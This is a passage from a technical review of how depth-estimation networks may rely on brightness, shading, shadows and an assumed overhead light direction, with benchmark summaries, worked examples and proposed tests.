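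Qwen3-VL-8B, one of eleven models tested, answered correctly in 94.4% of consistent scenes, 50.2% of scenes where size was misleading and 42.8% of scenes where height was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B dropped from 98.6% to 7.4% when height was misleading, so it nearly always chose the lower object. Accuracy far below 50% is much stronger evidence that a model follows a rule than accuracy near 50%, which confusion alone could produce. The effect also grew gradually as Zou and Marttinen strengthened the misleading cue.

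They repeated the test with real photographs by selecting object pairs whose size or height happened to be a misleading cue to depth. The same pattern appeared, with smaller drops. Selection keeps the images natural but leaves other properties uncontrolled. For example, a lamp or shelf that sits unusually high may differ from a chair on the floor in many ways besides height.

Neither version controlled luminance. The rendered scenes had a light at the camera and fog that thickened with depth, so brightness remained a valid depth cue in every condition. In the most striking result, a simple classifier applied to Qwen's internal representation of the objects found the correct depth order in 99.0% of height conflicts, more than twice as often as Qwen's answers were correct. Some of the depth information in that representation could have come from the light and the fog.

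The design would suit luminance well after a few changes. The experimenter would remove the camera light and fog, give both objects the same apparent size and height, and then choose how bright to paint each one. Nearer things look larger, but brightness has no such natural relation to distance, so "consistent" would have to mean consistent with the training set. For an endoscopy network, a bright near object and a dark far one would be consistent. A depth model would not need to be asked a question, since its predicted depths would show which object it places nearer and how large any error is.

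Kim and colleagues warn that the ratio between a model's use of two cues doesn't show how much it uses either one. A model that follows one cue in 8% of cases and another in 2% has the same ratio as one that follows them in 80% and 20%. Studies should therefore report the effect of luminance in metres or per cent of depth, next to the effect of size or height, and not only as a preference for one cue over the other.

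### A signed test

Painting whole objects tests whether a model compares brightness between objects, which people mostly do not do. The dark-is-deep rule concerns points on the same surface, so testing it requires edits that follow the depth map, much like those Hibbard and colleagues showed to human observers.

In this example, a crumpled grey cloth is about a metre from the camera, and the experimenter marks two ridges and two folds. One edited version of the image has brighter ridges and darker folds, and another has darker ridges and brighter folds. A shuffled control applies the same changes equally often to ridges and folds. The table gives invented depth predictions, in millimetres, for a metric model with a moderate dark-is-deep rule.

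| Version | Ridge 1 | Ridge 2 | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Mean fold minus mean ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,040 | 1,042 | 40 |
| Ridges +10%, folds −10% | 997 | 999 | 1,045 | 1,047 | 48 |
| Ridges −10%, folds +10% | 1,003 | 1,005 | 1,039 | 1,041 | 36 |
| Shuffled: Ridge 1 and Fold 1 +10%, Ridge 2 and Fold 2 −10% | 997 | 1,005 | 1,039 | 1,047 | 42 |

The signed effect is half the difference between the two opposite edits, or (48 − 36) / 2 = 6 millimetres. The effect of editing regardless of direction is their average minus the original gap, or (48 + 36) / 2 − 40 = 2 millimetres. The shuffled control's gap is also 2 millimetres larger than the original, so this increase comes from the edit itself and not from the link between brightness and depth.

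The control gives a second estimate of the rule. Compared with the original, the two darkened points moved 3 and 5 millimetres farther away, an average of 4. The brightened points moved 3 and 1 millimetres closer, an average of 2, so the difference between the two pairs is again 6 millimetres. If the control had shown no such difference, the opposite edits might have worked in another way, for example by making the cloth look more or less like the cloths in the training set. An error score would not show this pattern, because if the original predictions were correct, the error would rise in all three edited versions whichever way the points moved.

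Scale-and-shift alignment could also hide the result. In the version with brighter ridges, the predicted relief is 48 millimetres instead of 40, but a multiplier of 40/48 and a suitable offset bring all four points back to within 0.2 millimetres of their original depths. A relative model could follow the rule and still appear almost perfectly stable. One remedy is to edit a single object and fit the scale and shift only to the rest of the picture. The shuffled control is less vulnerable because no single multiplier and offset can undo changes that differ between points at the same depth.

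The edit should change the light rather than the stored pixel values, because with a γ of 2.2, 10% more light raises a pixel value by only about 4.4%. The control should keep the brightness changes smooth, because shuffling individual pixels would create visible noise. In a training experiment, Ali and colleagues solved a similar problem by moving masks from one image to another, which preserved the masks' sizes and shapes but broke their link to the scene. A brightness pattern based on another scene's depth map would do the same here. Ali and colleagues also averaged results within each scene before comparing scenes, because pixels from the same scene are not independent tests.

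A search found no study that has run this signed test on a current depth model or tested one with inverted luminance. A first test could use Lau and colleagues' edited images, without new photographs. Someone would need to record, for each object, whether the edit brightened or darkened it and whether Depth Anything then estimated it to be nearer or farther than before.

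## Tests that relight the same scene

Relighting a scene, for example by opening a curtain, changes pixel brightness in the image and moves the shadows and highlights, but the true depth stays the same. Editing the brightness of a finished photograph leaves the shadows and highlights where they were.

### Three ways to change the light

Rendering gives researchers the most control. With a computer model of a scene, they can add, move or dim a lamp and produce a new image from exactly the same viewpoint, and the software also supplies the depth of every pixel. However, as in synthetic training sets, a simplified renderer can give hollows the wrong brightness, so a depth model could fail on an image that no real room would produce.

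Photographing a real scene twice gives realistic light, but other things change between the shots. If a camera with a focal length of 1,400 pixels slips sideways by 1 millimetre, an object 1 metre away moves 1.4 pixels in the image, and the predicted depth appears to change all along its outline. Automatic exposure can cancel the change in lighting. If the lamp dims to a quarter of its brightness and the camera exposes for four times as long, the two photographs look nearly the same. With a fixed exposure, the darker photograph has more noise. Without a depth sensor, there is no way to tell which of two predictions is closer to the true depth.

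An image generator can relight a photograph without access to the scene, but it has to infer the scene's shape to place the shadows, and it can get the shape wrong. If it mistakes a doorway painted on a wall for a real one, it will shade the flat paint like an opening, and a depth model that makes the same mistake will look consistent across the original and relit images. A generator may also have learned from photographs that dim rooms have dark backgrounds, in which case its relit images contain the correlation that the test should break. It may even move an edge or redraw a chair, which changes the true depth.

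*OpenDepth* argues that image editors preserve the structure of a scene better than text-to-image generators, because editors learn to change the style of an existing image. An editor is therefore the safer choice for relighting, but it may still alter the structure. The depth model in that paper starts from an image editor, so a test on pictures relit by the same editor could miss mistakes that the two share. One way to check a relighter is to run it on rendered scenes, where its output can be compared with the correct relit image. The tests below use rendering, photography or simple darkening.

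### The PDE benchmark

Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested nine depth models on scenes randomly generated by a computer program. Their benchmark, PDE, has 38 scenes, each containing a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. They made twelve kinds of change to the scenes, one at a time, which gave 13,693 variations. The lighting changes add or remove lamps, alter their strength and colour temperature, and switch between spotlights and lamps that shine in all directions.

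PDE scores each model on the object alone, using three measures. Let Δ be the AbsRel between two depth maps, x₀ the prediction for the original scene, and x₁ to x_N the predictions for its N variations. Then

average error: μ = (1/(N+1)) · Σ Δ(xᵢ, true depth), summed from i = 0 to N,

accuracy instability: σ = (1/N) · Σ (Δ(xᵢ, true depth) − μ)², summed from i = 0 to N,

self-inconsistency: κ = (1/N) · Σ Δ(xᵢ, x₀)², summed from i = 1 to N.

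If a model's error is 1.6% on the original scene and 1.4% and 1.8% on two relit versions, the average error is 1.6% and the instability is (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. Instability measures how much the size of the error varies, while self-inconsistency compares the predictions directly. Nugent and colleagues computed self-inconsistency for only five of the models because the other four are relative models.

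| Change | Average error | Accuracy instability | Self-inconsistency (five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Object made larger, camera moved back | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Object's material | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| All materials in the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Camera rolled | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Camera moved and zoomed | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |
| Mean over all changes tested | 1.80 | 0.33 | 1.78 |

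The average errors must be percentages. Read as fractions, they would give a mean error of 172% in the lighting test, which is impossible when about 81% of pixels were within 2.8% of their true depth. The instability values are probably standard deviations. The formula for instability is a variance, but Nugent and colleagues give the instability of another error measure in centimetres, and a variance would be in square centimetres. If the values are standard deviations, changing the lighting typically changed the error by 0.18 percentage points. If they are variances, the figure is about 0.42 points, which is still small.

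Across the nine models, lighting instability ranged from 0.13 for Depth Anything V2 and UniDepthV2 to 0.25 for MiDaS, the oldest design in the group. Depth Pro had the lowest error under changed lighting, at 1.10%, but its instability of 0.19 was slightly above average. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the models are very robust to lighting, and point out that their lighting changes included strong shadows. They illustrate failures caused by camera rotation, zoom, occlusion and strange shapes, but do not describe any individual lighting failure.

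The material swaps are also relevant, since a new material usually changes an object's reflectance. Nugent and colleagues say that many models had high error and instability on these swaps, but their averages only partly support this. The average error for both kinds of swap was below the mean for all changes, and instability was above the mean only when every material in the scene changed. Self-inconsistency is clearer evidence, as it was higher for both swaps than for lighting. A swap from wood to metal changes texture and gloss along with luminance, so the result does not show which of these affected the predictions.

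### What stable accuracy can hide

For the five models with a self-inconsistency score, the average error under changed lighting was 1.57%. The predictions for relit scenes differed from the originals by 1.44%, or by about 1.2% if the published value is a squared difference. So relighting changed the predictions by nearly as much as their average error, even though it hardly changed their accuracy. At a distance of 2 metres, 1.44% is about 3 centimetres.

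This can happen when errors change direction. Suppose a fold in a cushion is 2.00 metres away, and a model predicts 2.03 metres in one light and 1.97 in another. The error is 1.5% both times, so accuracy instability is zero, but the predicted depth has changed by 6 centimetres. Using brightness as a cue for depth could cause this, but so could predicting object edges in slightly different places in each light. Nugent and colleagues found that self-consistency improved when they ignored pixels near an object's outline.

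Scale-and-shift alignment hides more of the effect of lighting, because PDE normally fits the scale and shift to the object alone. If a chair's predicted depth increases by 20 centimetres throughout when the light dims, the chair counts as unmoved. Nugent and colleagues also scored the five models with a fitted scale but no shift. Lighting instability rose from 0.18 to 0.92, or from just over half the mean for all changes to about four-fifths of it. Lighting was still among the milder changes, but it no longer stood out as mild.

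Even this stricter score can hide errors in absolute distance. Suppose the front of the chair is 2.0 metres away and the back is 2.5, but the model predicts 2.2 and 2.7. The best multiplier, 0.919, turns the predictions into 2.02 and 2.48, reducing the error from 9% to 0.9%. PDE has no score without alignment, so it cannot show whether a metric model places objects farther away as the light dims.

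The lighting changes themselves are also a weak test of the dark-is-deep rule. Dimming every lamp equally cannot test for the rule, just as changing the exposure cannot, and a different colour temperature need not change which parts are darker. Adding a lamp may light up some hollows while throwing others into shadow. A score averaged over these changes mixes images where the rule still works with images where it fails. Reversing the correlation would take something like a lamp inside an open cabinet, so that the back is brighter than the frame. The signed luminance test could then be run with real light, by recording whether the predicted back moves closer. (Nugent and colleagues do ask in their introduction what happens when light comes from below, but give no separate result for it.)

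### Training on eleven illuminations

In an earlier test, lighting affected depth models more. The best indoor models in 2021 were trained on far less varied images than today's. In *Consistent Depth Prediction under Various Illuminations using Dilated Cross Attention*, Zhang and Xian (2021) built a dataset called Vari by rendering 47 indoor scenes from many viewpoints, with 11 illuminations for each view. The illuminations combined indoor lamps, ambient light and sunlight from different times of day. Many rooms contained glass, mirrors and metal. Sensors measure the depth of these materials badly, but a renderer records it exactly.

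To address this, they added a second branch to the network. It processes a wide area of the image and produces a map of weights, which the network multiplies into its features. The weights are meant to strengthen features that capture edges and layout and weaken those that capture lighting. Adding the branch lowered AbsRel on Vari from 17.4% to 16.1%. Three leading models of the time scored between 17.0% and 19.2%.

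All these models were trained on Vari with all 11 illuminations, so the scores do not show how well a network predicts depth under a kind of light absent from its training. The scores are also averages over all the lights, so a model that is moderately wrong in every light can score the same as one that is right in most and badly wrong in a few. Zhang and Xian rely on example pictures to assess consistency, and in these the predictions of a competing model, AdaBins, changed a lot with the illumination.

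They also used a phone to photograph real scenes from one viewpoint under different lights, and mapped the difference between the two predicted depths. Their network's predictions changed less than those of AdaBins. They had no measured depth for these scenes, so the maps show how consistent the predictions are but not how accurate. On NYUv2, which has measured depth, their network was less accurate than AdaBins, with an AbsRel of 11.9% against 10.3%.

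### Too little light, or light misread

Models do much worse at night. As in the dark regions of endoscopic images, the cause could be a brightness shortcut or noise that hides the texture. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number a pixel collects varies randomly by about the square root of the average. If the average is 10,000 photons, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. With a hundredth of the light, the average is 100 photons and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. A plaster wall whose texture varies in brightness by 3% is easy to make out in the brighter image and nearly invisible in the darker one.

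A renderer could separate depth errors caused by missing information from those caused by using brightness as a depth cue. Dimming all the lamps by the same factor and adding realistic noise removes information but leaves the same points darker than others. To test the brightness cue, a lamp can be moved into a hollow with the noise held constant, which changes which points are darker without removing information. A longer exposure helps only with errors caused by noise. Research on low-light depth estimation has mostly treated darkness as missing information.

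In *DepthDark*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute the errors of current models at night to lost information and amplified noise. Night photographs with accurate depth are scarce, so they made artificial ones from about 74,000 rendered daytime images. Their program darkens each image, then adds glare from randomly placed lights and four kinds of noise, including the photon noise described above. They then adapted Depth Anything V2 to these images by adding a small module that receives a greyscale copy of the image and combines detail at several scales.

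On nuScenes-Night, a set of night driving scenes, AbsRel fell from 27.2% to 21.0%. On RobotCar-Night, recorded in Oxford, it fell from 23.5% to 15.7%. There, the artificial images alone reduced the error to 18.3%, and the new module alone reduced it to 17.7%.

The darkening step multiplies each pixel value by a factor between 0.4 and 1 and raises the result to a power of about 2. With a factor of 0.5 and a power of 2, a ridge with a value of 0.8 becomes 0.16 and a fold with a value of 0.4 becomes 0.04. The fold is still darker, and the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 4. Daytime shadows also stay in place. Apart from the glare, then, nothing in these images would train a network out of the dark-is-deep rule. The improvement probably comes from training on noise, glare and low light levels, which fits Zeng and colleagues' explanation.

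*OpenDepth* also trains its depth model on darkened copies of daytime images. Every copy has added noise, and some also have fog, snow, blur or reduced contrast. Two extra training goals push the network to treat the clean and degraded images alike. Its early features for the degraded image must match those for the clean one, and it must reconstruct the clean image as well as predict depth. The table gives AbsRel in per cent. Depth Anything-AC is a version of Depth Anything that other researchers had already adapted to bad weather and poor light.

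| Model | KITTI by day | KITTI, artificially darkened | nuScenes-Night | RobotCar-Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| Depth Anything-AC | 8.3 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 22.7 |
| Depth Pro | 6.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 17.0 |

Only the first two columns come close to comparing the same scenes in different conditions. The night sets are separate recordings with different cameras and traffic, so part of the rise in error from day to night may not be due to light. On the darkened KITTI images, OpenDepth's error doubles, and its lead over Depth Anything V2 shrinks from 2.0 percentage points to 0.4. On the real night sets, it leads by 5.5 and 6.9 points.

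This is odd for a method whose strength comes from handling darkness, so some of its advantage at night must have another source. Before any training on degraded images, the model's error on nuScenes-Night was already down to 18.0%, which accounts for about a third of its lead there. Training on degraded images lowered the error to 16.6%, matching the features to 14.8%, and reconstructing the clean image to 14.5%.

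These scores are not comparable with those of Zeng and colleagues. The two papers report different errors for Depth Anything V2 on nuScenes-Night, 27.2% and 20.0%, so their tests must have differed. Both papers report only the size of the errors, not their direction. The scores also don't cover the black night sky, which has no measured depth.

### Shadows on the Moon

The Moon has no air to scatter sunlight, so it has no haze and its shadows are much darker than Earth's. *LuMon* (Sekmen, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on lunar and Moon-like scenes. Three of its six image sets matter most here. LuSNAR is synthetic, Chang'e-3 contains photographs from the Chinese lunar mission of that name, and CHERI was shot at a dark test site on Earth.

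The darkest pixels of each set were marked as shaded and scored separately. The table shows the results for Depth Anything V2 after scale-and-shift alignment. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, gives the typical size of an error in metres and weights large errors more heavily.

| Image set | AbsRel, whole image | AbsRel, shaded | RMSE, whole image (m) | RMSE, shaded (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LuSNAR | 45% | 66% | 2.89 | 2.86 |
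| Chang'e-3 | 6% | 7% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| CHERI | 54% | 72% | 4.14 | 5.18 |

On LuSNAR, the error in metres is the same for shaded and lit pixels, but the error as a share of distance is nearly 50% higher in shade. This is probably because the shaded pixels are closer to the camera, where an error of a given size is a larger share of the distance. On Chang'e-3, shade makes almost no difference, and Sekmen and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs are full of harsh shadow anyway. The reference depth may also contribute, because it comes from a stereo network and the researchers removed pixels where its result was uncertain, which could have excluded the darkest shadows.

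Sekmen and colleagues conclude that craters and rocks are a much greater problem than shade, but their LuSNAR figures do not clearly support this. For 11 of the 14 models, absolute relative error (AbsRel) was higher in shaded regions than in craters, although results were more mixed for the share of pixels within 25% of the true depth.

Every model failed on CHERI. For Depth Anything V2, AbsRel was 174% in the nearest part of the scene and 25% in the farthest. A positive depth estimate can be too small by at most 100%, so an average of 174% means that the model placed many near surfaces much too far away. A model that misread darkness as distance could produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned nothing from the image. Suppose half the pixels are 3 metres away and half are 15, and the prediction is pure noise. The best alignment shrinks the noise to almost nothing and places everything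 at the average, 9 metres, which makes the near pixels 200% too far and the far ones 40% too near.

Black pixels can also cause large depth errors when there is no shadow. On a well-lit set of images from Mount Etna, Depth Pro's average AbsRel was about 24,000% because of the black border left by stereo rectification. Cropping the border restored normal performance.

Depth Anything-AC was the best model on CHERI, with an AbsRel of 35%, but the worst of the 14 on the real lunar photographs, with 22%. Its training on artificially darkened images therefore did not generalize to lunar lighting as a whole.

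As a remedy, Sekmen and colleagues trained Depth Anything V2 further on LuSNAR. Its error fell from 45% to 7% on LuSNAR and from 26% to 13% on a second lunar simulator, but only from 54% to 50% on CHERI. They describe the results on several real datasets, including Chang'e-3, as marginal improvements, but the error on Chang'e-3 rose from 6% to 8%, and in shaded regions from 7% to 10%. The extra training may have taught the model how brightness and depth go together in simulated lunar light. Rendering the LuSNAR scenes again with the sun in a different place would test this, because a model that had learned the terrain itself should keep most of its improvement.

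## Shading, shadows and the assumed direction of light

The dark-is-deep rule uses luminance to judge distance, but shading relates luminance to the slope of a surface, as on the corrugated roof in sunlight. A model that relies on shading can work even when dark points are not far away, but it needs a known or assumed light direction.

### From brightness to slope

For a matte surface and one distant light of strength 1,

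luminance = reflectance × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the direction of the light and the surface normal, the line that sticks straight out of the surface. Luminance is highest where the surface faces the light and falls to zero where the light only grazes it.

The formula does not contain distance, so to get depth from it, an observer has to estimate the slopes and add them up across the image. If a surface tilts back by 30 degrees over a stretch 2 centimetres wide as seen from the front, its far end is 2 × tan 30° = 1.15 centimetres deeper than its near end. The sum gives the relief of the surface but not its distance from the camera. *ReDepth Anything* (2025), a method that uses shading to refine depth maps, works only with relative depth, partly for this reason.

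### A bump and a dent

Suppose a wall with a reflectance of 0.5 has a round bump on it, and a lamp shines from 40 degrees above the line of sight. The upper part of the bump faces 30 degrees upward, the centre faces the viewer and the lower part faces 30 degrees downward. These parts face 10, 40 and 70 degrees away from the light, respectively. In a dent of the same shape, the upper part faces downward and the lower part upward.

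| | Upper part | Centre | Lower part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same image. Luminance depends on cos θ, where θ is the angle between the surface normal and the light. If φ is the upward tilt of the surface and s is the angle of the light above the line of sight, then θ = φ − s. Turning the bump into a dent changes the sign of φ, and moving the lamp from above to below changes the sign of s. Together these changes reverse the sign of θ, which leaves the luminance the same because cos(−θ) = cos θ. Chen and Tyler describe the same ambiguity for a hemisphere lit from one side or the other.

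Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, add that flattened or tilted versions of a surface can fit the same image if the light and the reflectance change to match. They point out that real scenes often contain other clues, such as cast shadows, highlights and repeated texture. Dark-is-deep can help too. In the table, the centres of the dent and the bump are equally bright, but under an overcast sky the centre of the dent would be darker.

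Turning the picture upside down can show which rule a model follows. For the image in the first row, a dark-is-deep rule would make the dark lower part the farthest. That patch would still be the farthest after the turn, so the predicted relief would turn with the picture. A model that assumed light from above would predict a bump before the turn and a dent after it. A plain shaded disc is a better test image than a living room because it has no right way up, while a living room looks very unusual upside down.

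### Light from above

People usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that light comes from above. *Where is the light?* cites work from 1786 on the ambiguity.

In *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, Adams and Elder (2014) measured the direction people assume light comes from. They showed people two shaded objects whose bright sides pointed in opposite directions and asked whether one of them was convex or concave, rotating the shading in steps of 15 degrees. From the answers, they estimated that the assumed direction of light peaks 3.0 degrees from straight overhead, with a standard error of 3.8 degrees. The peak is broad, about 69 degrees wide at half its height.

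*Where is the sun?* (1998) found a preference for light from slightly left of overhead, both in experiments and in two thousand years of art. The preferred direction correlated strongly with handedness. The average direction from Adams and Elder is close to overhead, and its error is too large to confirm or rule out a small shift.

People also tend to assume a single light. Adams and Elder showed observers pairs of objects. When both were matte, observers usually saw one bulge and one hollow, as a single light would require. They saw two bulges more often when one object had a glossy highlight. They judged an object convex 64% of the time when it had the only highlight, and 46% of the time when only its neighbour had one. Adams and Elder attribute this to the rims of hollows, which can block the light that would otherwise produce a highlight.

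A preference for convex shapes can outweigh the assumption about light. In one experiment in *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows*, observers mostly saw shaded discs as convex, whatever light direction the shading implied. This complicates tests of models, because a model that predicts a bump in an image lit from below may have a bias towards convex shapes and none about the direction of light.

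The assumption also adapts to circumstances. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that a real lamp near the picture influenced the shape people saw, even when its light could not reach the picture. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* compared novices with experts who were used to aerial images with light from below. The experts had a weaker bias towards light from above, and some had the opposite bias. This is modest evidence that visual experience changes the assumption, because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042, one-tailed) and the test's 10 degrees of freedom suggest about twelve participants.

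For people, "above" depends partly on gravity. *Gravity-dependent change in the ‘light-from-above’ prior* tested seven men in twelve tilted postures and found that the assumed direction of light changed with their orientation. A depth network cannot sense gravity, so its "above" can only be the top of the picture, unless it works out the camera's tilt from the scene.

### How models read ambiguous shading

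Han and colleagues tested several models on images of smooth surfaces, including rings and a star, that could be read as either convex or concave. Two of the models, Marigold, which predicts depth, and Wonder3D, which predicts surface orientation, were made from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and both tended to choose the shape that fits light from above. The original Depth Anything interpreted some of the same images the other way. In a picture of rounded cobbles lit from below, Marigold and Wonder3D predicted dents, while Depth Anything predicted bumps.

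Depth Anything's prediction matches the surface that produced the cobble image, but the shading fits dents equally well, so the match is not evidence that the model estimates depth better. It may just tend to predict bumps. Turning the image upside down would also help test this, because a model with that tendency should still predict bumps, whereas one that assumes light from below should switch to dents.

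The evidence is a small number of example images, and the study doesn't report how often each model's output fit each lighting direction. Marigold and Wonder3D may also have inherited the same bias from Stable Diffusion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. For two satellite images of Martian craters, which people often mistake for mountains, each of these models produced only one of the two possible shapes.

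A training experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence of how such a bias can arise. Han and colleagues built a small model that proposes a surface for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels and adjusts the patches until they fit together. It starts from random noise, so repeated runs can produce different shapes. They trained two versions on images of the same objects. The light came from above and below equally often in the first version's images, and from above in 80% of the second's. They ran each version 50 times on an image that looks concave if the light is overhead. The first version produced a balanced mix of bumps and dents, while the second produced dents more often.

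Only the lighting differed between the two training sets, so the uneven lighting must have caused the bias. Ordinary photographs probably have a similar imbalance, since the sun and ceiling lamps are overhead. Shading carries real information about shape, so relying on it is not in itself a shortcut. It can become one when a model also assumes a fixed direction of light, which works on most photographs but makes the model mistake bumps for dents when the lamp is on the floor.

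The shapes in the training set also matter. Han and colleagues normally added a copy of each interior patch with its relief reversed, so that bumps and dents were equally common in training. Without these copies, the model produced a less even mix of the two solutions, especially for circular patterns. The researchers suspect this happened because most of the round objects in the training set were convex. A network could therefore learn a preference for bumps from the shapes it is trained on, as well as an assumption about light from how those shapes are lit.

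Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. *Marigold V2* (2026) starts from an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, instead of Stable Diffusion, so it may not share the first Marigold's bias. A brief search found no test of assumed light direction in newer depth models, and the relighting benchmarks do not report results for light from below.

*ReDepth Anything* gives a practical reason to run such a test. It relights a predicted depth map and adjusts the depth using what an image generator has learned about how natural objects are shaded. If the generator is biased toward light from above, the adjustment could introduce that bias into the depth map.

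### A network with the sky built in

In an older study, *Outdoor inverse rendering from a single image using multiview self-supervision*, Yu and Smith (2021) trained a network to split an outdoor photograph into surface orientation, reflectance and shadow, and computed the lighting from these. The network's output matched what people see in the well-known plates illusion, where plates seem to bulge out or curve in depending on which way up the picture is, but Yu and Smith had given the network information about natural light.

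The network reconstructed all the plates as convex when the picture was one way up and as concave when it was upside down. In both cases, it estimated that the light came from above, as people assume. It matched human perception less closely when the picture lay on its side. People then alternate between seeing the plates as convex and as concave, whereas the network reconstructed some parts of the picture as convex and others as concave. Its estimate of the light direction was an average of the two readings and was again roughly from above.

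This agreement does not show that the network learned the human assumption from photographs, because training also penalised unusual lighting. Yu and Smith based that penalty on a statistical model of natural light built from 79 outdoor panoramas. They rotated each panorama all the way around its vertical axis but tilted it by no more than 30 degrees, which kept the sky overhead. The network may have learned the same assumption from the photographs, but the experiment cannot separate the two influences.

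The network differed from people on another illusion, a photograph of a turbine blade with an S-shaped cross-section. People tend to see the blade as a cylinder, even though a cylinder would have to be lit differently from the rest of the scene, while the network recovered the S shape. Yu and Smith suggest that the network had a weaker bias toward convex shapes than people have, and note that their method uses one lighting estimate for the whole image.

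### Finding shadows inside a network

A network has access to a cue if its internal features contain the relevant information. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes its output. For example, a network could encode shadows because they help it recognise objects, without using them to estimate depth.

The light-and-shadow task in *DepthCues* tests whether a network's features contain the information needed to match shadows with objects. Each example marks one object and one shadow in a photograph, and the task is to decide whether they belong together. The researchers averaged a network's features over each marked area, subtracted one average from the other and trained a small classifier on the difference, leaving the network unchanged. Accuracy was 84.7% with features from Depth Anything V2 and 84.0% with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose network that learns from unlabelled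 images. With CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, it was 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A linear classifier did little better than guessing even with the two best networks, so the information is present but takes further processing to extract.

Matching a shadow to its owner does not require any judgement of depth or slope. A model could match a cyclist's shadow by its shape and still predict a hole in the road where the shadow falls. Across the 20 networks in the benchmark, better scores on the task tended to go with better depth estimates, which is compatible with reliance on shadows. Both could also improve with better features for spatial tasks in general. (They are less likely to reflect better features for every purpose, because the scores correlated only weakly with accuracy at classifying objects.)

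In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model relies on particular cues. They split DINOv2's internal activity into 32,000 recurring features and measured how much each one contributed to a linear depth predictor. They then edited images to remove particular cues, for instance by blurring small areas to suppress shadows, and recorded which of the most important depth features responded. The features formed three main groups, one responding to perspective lines, one to soft shading and cast shadows, and one to sudden changes in fine detail.

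The shadow features contribute to the depth predictor's output, which is evidence that the predictor uses them. But DINOv2 does not predict depth alone, and a full depth model such as Depth Anything adds further training and a more complex decoder, which may use the features differently. Fel and colleagues also measured how the edits changed the features, not the predicted depth, so the results do not show whether darkening a patch would make its predicted position nearer or farther. Blurring a shadow can also remove fine texture.

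### Removing the shading

*Cue3D* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much seven models rely on cues such as texture and shading by changing the input pictures and measuring the loss in accuracy. Each model generates a complete 3D object from one picture, including the parts the camera cannot see. The test pictures showed 412 household items and 500 toys, rendered under varied lighting. The study replaced each object's texture with a checkerboard, random noise, an unrelated material or plain grey, and rendered every version with and without the effects of light. It compared the generated surface with the true one by Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from points on each surface to the nearest points on the other.

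Changing the texture barely affected three of the leading models as long as the shading remained. Removing the shading made every model less accurate, although keeping the original texture reduced the drop in accuracy somewhat, especially for the toys. The comparison with the original texture is the most informative, because an unlit grey object is only a flat silhouette, and a large error there is mainly due to how little information the picture contains.

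Li and colleagues also tried adding cues. They reduced the household pictures to line drawings, then used an image generator to give the drawings new shading and texture. The table shows Chamfer distance multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better.

| Input | InstantMesh | SF3D | Trellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 54.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| Line drawing | 66.1 | 79.5 | 51.3 |
| Line drawing with generated shading and texture | 59.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |

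The generated appearance recovered 58% of the lost accuracy for InstantMesh and 68% for SF3D, but only 11% for Trellis. These gains cannot be attributed to shading alone, because the generator also added texture. It may also have produced shading that did not fit the true shape, which could explain why Trellis gained so little.

*Cue3D* gives the clearest evidence in this group that models rely on the effects of light, but it tests models that generate isolated objects, not models that estimate the depth of whole scenes. Its unlit pictures remove shading on slopes, darkness in hollows, cast shadows and highlights all at once, so the models could be using luminance as a sign of slope, of distance or of both. To separate these uses, researchers could render the objects under a single lamp without cast shadows, which keeps the shading on slopes but not the dark hollows, and then under even light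 from all sides, which does the opposite. If the lamp moved from above the object to below it, a model that assumed overhead light should start to confuse bumps with dents.

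## Shortcuts in stereo networks

A stereo network has less reason than a monocular one to treat dark points as distant. Where both views show a distinctive spot, the spot's shift from one view to the other gives its depth, whatever its brightness. But the network still has to learn to recognise the same spot in two images, and it has to estimate depth by other means where no match exists. Brightness can therefore cause two kinds of error. The network may match the wrong points because their colours happen to agree, or it may infer distance from brightness on surfaces that are blank or hidden from one view. Nearly all the published evidence concerns wrong matches.

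### From two images to a disparity map

*Displacement-Invariant Cost Computation for Efficient Stereo Matching* (Zhong, Loop and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical design. A small network processes each image separately and describes every location by a list of numbers, called features. Depending on training, the features may capture the shape of an edge or little more than raw colour. If they capture little more than colour, the network will match points by colour.

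The network then builds a cost volume. For each point in the left image and each candidate disparity d, it compares the left features with the right features d pixels further to the left, and stores a cost that is low for a good match. Some networks reduce the comparison to a single similarity score. Others, including PSMNet, join the two lists of features, and later layers compute how well they match. Joining the lists keeps the left image's features, so the later layers could also estimate disparity from the left image alone, as a monocular network does.

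To turn costs into a disparity, many networks take a weighted average of the candidates:

disparity = Σ d × exp(−c_d) / Σ exp(−c_d),

where c_d is the cost of candidate d. A refinement stage then sharpens the edges and fills the gaps. In the network of Zhong and colleagues, this stage receives the left image again, along with the rough disparity map and a measure of how undecided the costs were at each pixel. A rule that converts brightness into distance could easily enter here.

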